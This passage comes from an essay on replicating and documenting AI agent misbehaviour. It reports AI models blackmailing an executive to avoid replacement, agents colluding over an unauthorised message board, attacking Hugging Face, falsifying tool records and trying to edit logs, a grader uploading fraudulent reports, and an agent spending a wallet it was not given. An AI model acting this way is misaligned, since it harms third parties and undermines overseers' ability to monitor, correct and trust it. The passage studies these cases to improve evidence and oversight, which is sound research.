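The 40% and the 5% are both correct, but reporting only the 40% would make the agent look eight times as unreliable as it is in ordinary use. Restarting from several points can also show where the run went wrong. If the rate is 5% from line 1 and 40% after line 3, the reasoning in between is worth examining.

### How many runs are enough

The 59 runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a 5% behaviour come from a short calculation. The chance that it doesn't appear in *n* independent runs is 0.95ⁿ, and this has to be no more than 5%:

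0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4

The restart with a 40% rate would need only six runs, which is the main practical reason to save an agent's state partway through.

The same calculation works in reverse when the behaviour never appears. After 20 clean runs, the highest rate that is still plausible is the one that would produce 20 clean runs 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

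The behaviour could therefore still occur in about 14% of runs.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 5% behaviour at least once | Highest plausible rate if it never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in a simulated AI lab where an agent could secretly alter a training run it objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%. Kimi K2.6 did something covert once, and the other ten models never did. For each of those ten, a true rate as high as 14% is still plausible. The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may exploit that model's weaknesses more than others'. They conclude that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but not which model is worst.

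Comparing two versions of an agent takes far more runs. The firm would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new instruction lowers a rate from 15% to 5%. Bjarnason and colleagues give much smaller numbers for benchmark scores, such as nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement, but each of their runs covers 500 tasks, so nine runs are 4,500 attempts.

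An author should also expect the behaviour to occur less often in later runs than in the first few. People usually write up an incident because it was striking, and a behaviour that appeared in two of the first three attempts may have done so only by chance. Choosing the number of reruns beforehand is better than stopping as soon as the behaviour recurs.

### What recurred in "Agentic Misalignment"

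No independent replication of *Agents of Chaos* appears to have been published. Apart from the shutdown experiments, the best-documented reruns of a striking agent case are those of Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment". In its most famous scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The study measured how often models used the affair to blackmail the executive.

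Anthropic released the code, and the case is unusually easy to rerun. The model receives one message with its role and goals and another with the emails, then writes its response. There are no live services, long-term memory or people to reproduce.

Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment* is a version of this code for Inspect, a widely used testing framework. Its maintainers ran six combinations of model and scenario ten times each and published the results alongside the original rates.

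| Model and scenario | Original | Ten new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail with no stated goal | 86% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 80% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, blackmail | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, blackmail | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4, leaking documents with no threat of replacement | 57% | 100% |

The blackmail recurred in three of the four models. GPT-4o's zero is consistent with a 15% rate, which would produce no cases in ten runs about 20% of the time. But each blackmail rate was lower than the original, and together the runs produced 26 cases in 50, compared with about 34 predicted by the original rates. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large well under 1% of the time. Leaking was more frequent than in the original, occurring in all ten runs, which would be very unlikely at a true rate of 57%. The grading, the models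 or something else probably changed between the original and the new version.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, ran the Inspect version on 22 models, with 100 runs per condition. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 91% of runs, compared with 80% in the original and 60% in the ten runs above. The gap between 60% and 91% is also hard to explain by chance. The study used GPT-4o as the grader instead of the default, Claude Sonnet 4. The Inspect version also produces two scores that sometimes disagree. The study reports the grader's verdict on whether the model carried out the act, while the Inspect Evals table reports a "harmfulness score". If a package contained the scenario but not the exact scoring rule, readers would have to guess how the runs were scored.

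So the claim that the behaviour exists holds up well, but the exact percentages don't. The behaviour also appears in newer models from other companies, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (95%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (99%).

Five newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, scored 0% or 1% in every condition. This doesn't cast doubt on the original finding, which was about different models. It also doesn't show that the companies have solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the scenario as a test, and a commenter suggested that this awareness explains its low rate. The scenario has also been public since 2025, so descriptions of it may have been in the newer models' training data.

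*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a much smaller replication, ran into the same difficulty. It tests a prompting method on the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario, with four models and three runs per combination. Every model clearly refused the espionage. Some blackmail answers hit the token limit partway through what read like a refusal. The paper had specified in advance that if no model misbehaved under ordinary prompting, it would treat the result as a failure to measure the method, not as evidence against the method. That rule was sensible because three runs without misbehaviour can't rule out a misbehaviour rate as high as 63%. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

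Publishing a scenario lets others check it but may spoil it for testing future models. Authors can publish the original scenario in full and keep back a few variants with different names and details. If a new model behaves well in the public version and badly in the private ones, it has probably learned to recognise the test.

### Sharing the package

Packages for agent studies don't yet have a common format. *AgentEval Evidence Lab* (2026) presents one attempt at a tool for packaging evidence from agents that work on whole code repositories. It was submitted to the Journal of Open Source Software on 5 March 2026. In April, the journal's page still showed that review had not started, so the submission was not yet a sign of quality.

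Authors can copy good practices from existing projects. Inspect Evals gives its version of "Agentic Misalignment" a version number, and the project's history separates the imported code from later changes. It also notes that it deliberately differs from the original in a setting that swaps the model's old and new goals. Anyone comparing results can then check whether they came from the same test. Yagubyan released the raw logs along with the tasks and analysis scripts, so readers can repeat the calculations without paying for 1,140 new runs. Gruber and Hilgert saved an image of the disk after each action so they could isolate what that action had changed.

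The best check is to give the package to a colleague who took no part in the study and has a clean machine. The colleague should first reproduce the published counts from the saved logs, then start one fresh run, without asking the author anything. Each question the colleague would need to ask points to something missing from the package, such as a password for a test account, a file that existed only on the author's computer, or a message someone sent the agent by hand.

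## Logs that cannot be published in full

An author who has built a complete rerun package often can't post it online. The logs may contain customers' names, working passwords, details of unrepaired security holes, or written reasoning that the model's developer treats as a trade secret. These are good reasons to withhold part of a log, but withholding also protects an author who has made a mistake or has something to hide, so the author needs another way to show that the report is accurate.

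### Credentials in ordinary logs

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026. Of the 102,233 raw records, only 1,326 (1.3%) contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. But these records were spread over 16 of the 45 sessions, so an author who withheld every affected session would lose more than a third of the evidence.

Many strings that look like credentials are harmless. A stricter test found 208 matches from five different access keys. Each key appeared about 42 times on average, so an author who deletes only the copy they notice will leave dozens behind. The safest course is to cancel the key and then remove the copies before publishing anything.

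Khan and K S built a recorder called Soei that filters the log before storing it. For each type of event, Soei keeps only approved fields, which by default exclude messages, reasoning, commands and tool output. It replaces anything in the remaining text that looks like a credential with a labelled placeholder. When someone exports the record, Soei also replaces each file path with a salted hash, computed from the path and a secret value. The same path always produces the same hash, so readers can see that two entries concern the same file, but without the secret value they can't discover its name by hashing likely guesses.

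The filtered record was a fifth of the size of the raw transcripts, and a search found no credentials in it, but it would be a poor basis for most case studies. For the invoice run, it could show that the agent deleted files, but not that the agent then claimed to have compared them, and nobody can recover that missing message later. An author who expects to write about an agent's behaviour should keep the full log under restricted access, set a date for deleting it, and filter a copy.

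### Ways to show part of a log

| Method | What it gives outsiders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The original log with gaps | The missing words may be the ones that matter |
| Paraphrase | The sense of a passage | Readers depend on the author's choice of words |
| Sample | Some complete transcripts | Whoever picks the sample can shape the result |
| Controlled access | A chance for approved researchers to repeat the analysis | Everyone else has to trust those researchers |
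| Outside investigators | A second account from people with less at stake | The developer may still set the scope and edit the text |

Redaction works best with consistent placeholders. If the invoice firm replaces each customer's name with "Customer A", "Customer B" and so on, readers can still see that the agent sent A's reminder to B, which a black bar over every name would hide.

### Six days at OpenAI

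The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used all five methods. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a place to leave each other messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the benchmark graded them.

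Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They publish the terms of their access:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, covering the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the role of the benchmark (which OpenAI asked them to add) |
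| Period | 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose |
| Excluded | How the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs |
| Time on site | Six days in three visits |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with their original reasoning, and 1.2 million message board entries |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
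| Publication | The team could describe the scope and terms in general, and OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public |

Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that, except where they say otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This statement is much more useful to a reader than an unexplained gap, because the people who wrote it have seen the missing text.

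The statement is limited to the team's conclusions, so it doesn't cover information about the subjects that the terms excluded. It is also limited to deletions, but OpenAI's feedback also led the team to make corrections and change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their claims, but a reader has reason to put more weight on their counts than on their descriptions of what happened.

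The choice of dates for the transcripts also matters. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. By 19 July, they had administrator access to the software that held the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The team saw several agents try to delete or edit messages and saw none succeed, but it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy, when tampering would have been easier.

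### Were the transcripts complete?

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. It invited the team back twice, and each visit changed the findings.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then 200 more | The team could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | It began tracing messages to their authors, and found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
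| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | It could follow the agents' joint projects, and discovered that some tool records were false |

The team discovered the missing activity by checking the message board against the transcripts. These were separate records, and every message on the board should also have appeared in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The team drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the team's transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

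OpenAI had assembled those 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. Neither side could tell from reading them how much was missing. For the third visit, OpenAI used a broader and simpler rule, selecting the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This yielded 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

The team then drew another 100 messages. An AI model working for the team found the exact tool call that had written 93 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. For six others, it found the agent but not the tool call, usually because the transcript stopped too early or a restart had erased part of it. It could therefore trace 99 of the 100 messages to an agent, with an interval from about 95% to nearly 100%. (The rows of the team's results table add up to 101, so it may have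 listed one message twice.)

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. This is slightly too strong for the sample, since the interval reaches down to 95%. They also conclude that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, which fits the sample well. They estimated from the restarts alone that 3–4% of the agents' activity was missing, which is also consistent with the sample.

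The test starts from messages on this one board, so it can't show whether agents were also communicating elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the same software. The team had a similar impression but didn't check the figure carefully.

A complete set of transcripts can also contain false entries. Agents had falsified some tool records in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the team found was a small and obvious test. The team learned this only on the third visit, so a report published after the two planned days would not have included it.

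The team also corrected a misreading with the larger set. The word "PHASEONE" appeared in many messages, and they had taken it for a stage of some large project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover these in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by checking its computer's clock. They estimated the times in between by counting messages.

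If an agent sees 09:00 at message 10 and 10:00 at message 40, message 25 is halfway between them, so its estimated time is 09:30. This assumes that every message took equally long. If the agent spent 50 minutes waiting for a command just after message 12, the true time of message 25 would be about 09:55.

To measure the error, the team hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimating is easy. So the team also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The clock readings were right to within seconds, and the estimates to within a few minutes.

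A reader can make a further check, because OpenAI's own report lists events by the minute:

| Event (UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| Agents first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

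The times agree well, but the credential counts in the first row differ. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent found two, while OpenAI reports 14.

The reports also seem to disagree by seven hours about when the message board began. OpenAI gives 16:01 on 8 July for the first message, while Wijk and colleagues give about 23:00. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents left messages in folder names. The agent that started the board discovered that it could create folders, and seven hours later it used one to ask for help. OpenAI's entry is probably the first test folder. If so, the agents were not yet communicating on this board at 16:01, although OpenAI describes the event as setting up a communication channel.

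### Separating quotation from paraphrase

The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked the difference:

- Curly brackets enclose a paraphrase.
- Angle brackets inside a paraphrase enclose a part whose meaning they were unsure of.
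- Square brackets show where they or OpenAI removed something.

Readers can tell which words come from the log, which are the team's and which are partly a guess. The team also redacted part of one agent's name because it included the size of the agent's computing budget. The report calls this agent "PHASEONE[big]", so readers don't see the number but still know that the agent could run for much longer than its predecessor. The team left out one passage entirely because a paraphrase would have implied that they understood it.

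A paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation, especially about motives. Readers have the exact words of one agent, which wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" and then decided to continue. Another agent's question about whether a step is ethical is only paraphrased, so readers can't tell whether the agent used the word "ethical" or the team chose it to summarise something vaguer. When a developer limits the number of quotations, an author should use them for passages where a claim depends on particular words.

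Researchers may also lose access to the logs before they finish writing. Wijk and colleagues did much of their writing away from OpenAI, when they could no longer open the transcripts. They lost track of which agent had written one passage. For another story, they could not confirm that an agent had carried out the experiment it was planning. Anyone working under such terms should save the identifier and context of every passage they might use, and resolve any doubts about those passages before losing access.

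### Relying on AI analysts

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without them in the time available. They also think a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

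Some errors were easy to describe once someone noticed them. One analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure for an early draft. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project and labelled the change as something innocent. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

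The searches returned false matches and also missed real cases. One search, for agents that had considered telling a human about the attack, returned ten cases. The team read them and found that only three to six were real, and that none of those agents had told anyone. The search for falsified tool records missed cases that the team already knew about, so the true share is probably higher than 7%. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified records entirely.

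GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because it was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. Their concern is realistic, because in the latest case OpenAI has published, from 6 October, a model it used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, according to Forlini. Another company's model would have been less connected to the incident, but OpenAI would have had to show its unredacted logs to a competitor's model.

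The team checked what it could by reading many messages and selected parts of many transcripts, including some chosen at random. When a classifier could not reliably tell two kinds of message apart, the team merged the two kinds instead of publishing a doubtful number for each. But it had little or no time to read the analysis from some of the twelve searches.

The findings in the report therefore deserve different amounts of trust. The team measured the errors in its timestamps but not in its table of motives. For that table, an analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack and recorded that 97 wanted information about the grading system. Wijk and colleagues say beside the table that they had no time to inspect the analyst's labels in detail. Without that note, readers would probably have trusted the figure of 97 as much as the count of 93 traced messages.

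### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. It covers much that the outside team could not, including the agents' training, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. Some of this is unflattering, which makes it more credible than a reassurance would be, because a company has little reason to invent it. For example, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, almost two weeks before agents started the attack. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

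The best evidence in the report comes from outside OpenAI, because Hugging Face found the same attack in its own separate records. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found signs that its agents might be responsible. OpenAI then discovered Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of OpenAI's server had appeared in its investigation.

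The report gives much less detail about what the agents wrote. OpenAI summarises their reasoning but rarely quotes it. To illustrate how agents passed each other answers during training, it uses a message it calls "a hypothetical example". One chart shows misbehaviour rising over "some part of training", without specifying which part.

OpenAI also makes claims about its safeguards that outsiders can't test. It reports that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the software and instructions that customers get. It describes this software as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The report doesn't give the number of runs. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. To judge that claim, readers would need to know how often the system raises false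 alarms.

The two reports appear to conflict about the falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI was describing different runs. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference. OpenAI could resolve it without publishing any transcripts by naming the logs and runs its statement covers.

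### Nineteen cases and a wiki

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a public page. The earliest dates from January, and most are from May or June. Forlini describes several, including one in which an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment.

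OpenAI's account of the second case includes phrases from the model's reasoning. The model questioned whether it had permission, concluded "We can deploy!" and later described the money as "effectively abandoned". These phrases show that the model considered permission, but not how much reasoning came between the doubt and the decision, or whether the model had relevant instructions.

Outsiders also need something to compare the account with. The government website probably has its own record of the downloads, but OpenAI did not name the site and did not immediately respond when Fortune asked. The payment may be easier to confirm, since most cryptocurrencies have a public list of transactions. A transaction identifier would let anyone check the amount and time, though it might reveal who owns the wallet.

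| Source | Evidence it gives an outsider | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | Messages, marked quotations and paraphrases, counts with their methods, and a test of completeness | Nothing after 13 July, and very little on training |
| OpenAI's technical report | Events by the minute, some counts and charts, and contacts with Hugging Face | Hardly any of the agents' own words |
| OpenAI's 19 cases, as Forlini describes them | Dates, severity, a summary and short quotations | No way to tell which incidents are missing |

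In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They needed no permission from OpenAI because the agents had acted on a public site that kept its own log.

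OpenAI had known about the posts for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI said it had not disclosed them because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". For readers, the similarity is a reason to disclose, because a second incident in a different setting shows that the behaviour was not peculiar to the first.

### Weighing secrecy against verification

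A developer's reasons for withholding differ in how strong they are and how long they last.

| Reason | What to withhold | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Every copy, permanently | A labelled placeholder, and confirmation that the credential no longer works |
| Personal data | Names and identifying details | Consistent placeholders that show who did what |
| Security details | The technique, until the affected parties have repaired the fault | The time, the target and the result, with a date for reviewing the redaction |
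| Proprietary reasoning | Most of the full text | The passages on which claims depend, word for word |

The case for withholding security details is strong, and readers lose little because they can judge whether the agents knew that the attack was out of bounds without learning how it worked. The case weakens once the affected companies have repaired their systems, so a redaction justified in August may be unnecessary a year later.

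The case for withholding the agents' reasoning depends on how much would be published. A competitor might learn a lot from 1,300 complete transcripts, but probably little from another 70 short passages. Those passages would have given readers the agents' own words instead of the team's paraphrases on the questions where wording matters most. For these passages, the reader's need seems greater than the risk to the developer.

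Developers can also publish a hash of each withheld transcript, which would let a future investigator detect later changes but wouldn't reveal what the agents wrote. Hashes can't show that a transcript is missing, so OpenAI would also need to give the total number of transcripts and the rule it used to select them.

Controlled access could go further than it did at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR thinks outside investigators need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and eventually got nearly complete transcripts. It could not search the training data or run the model behind about 95% of the agents, to which OpenAI had restricted access even for its own researchers. That restriction is sensible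 for a model that has just broken into another company, but it prevents outsiders from testing why the agents acted as they did, for example by giving them only exercises that have a solution.

For now, developers decide whether such an investigation happens. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like these. Wijk and colleagues admit that an investigator who depends on an invitation has a reason to be tactful. A legal right to see the records would remove that pressure, and could also stop the developer from choosing the dates and questions.
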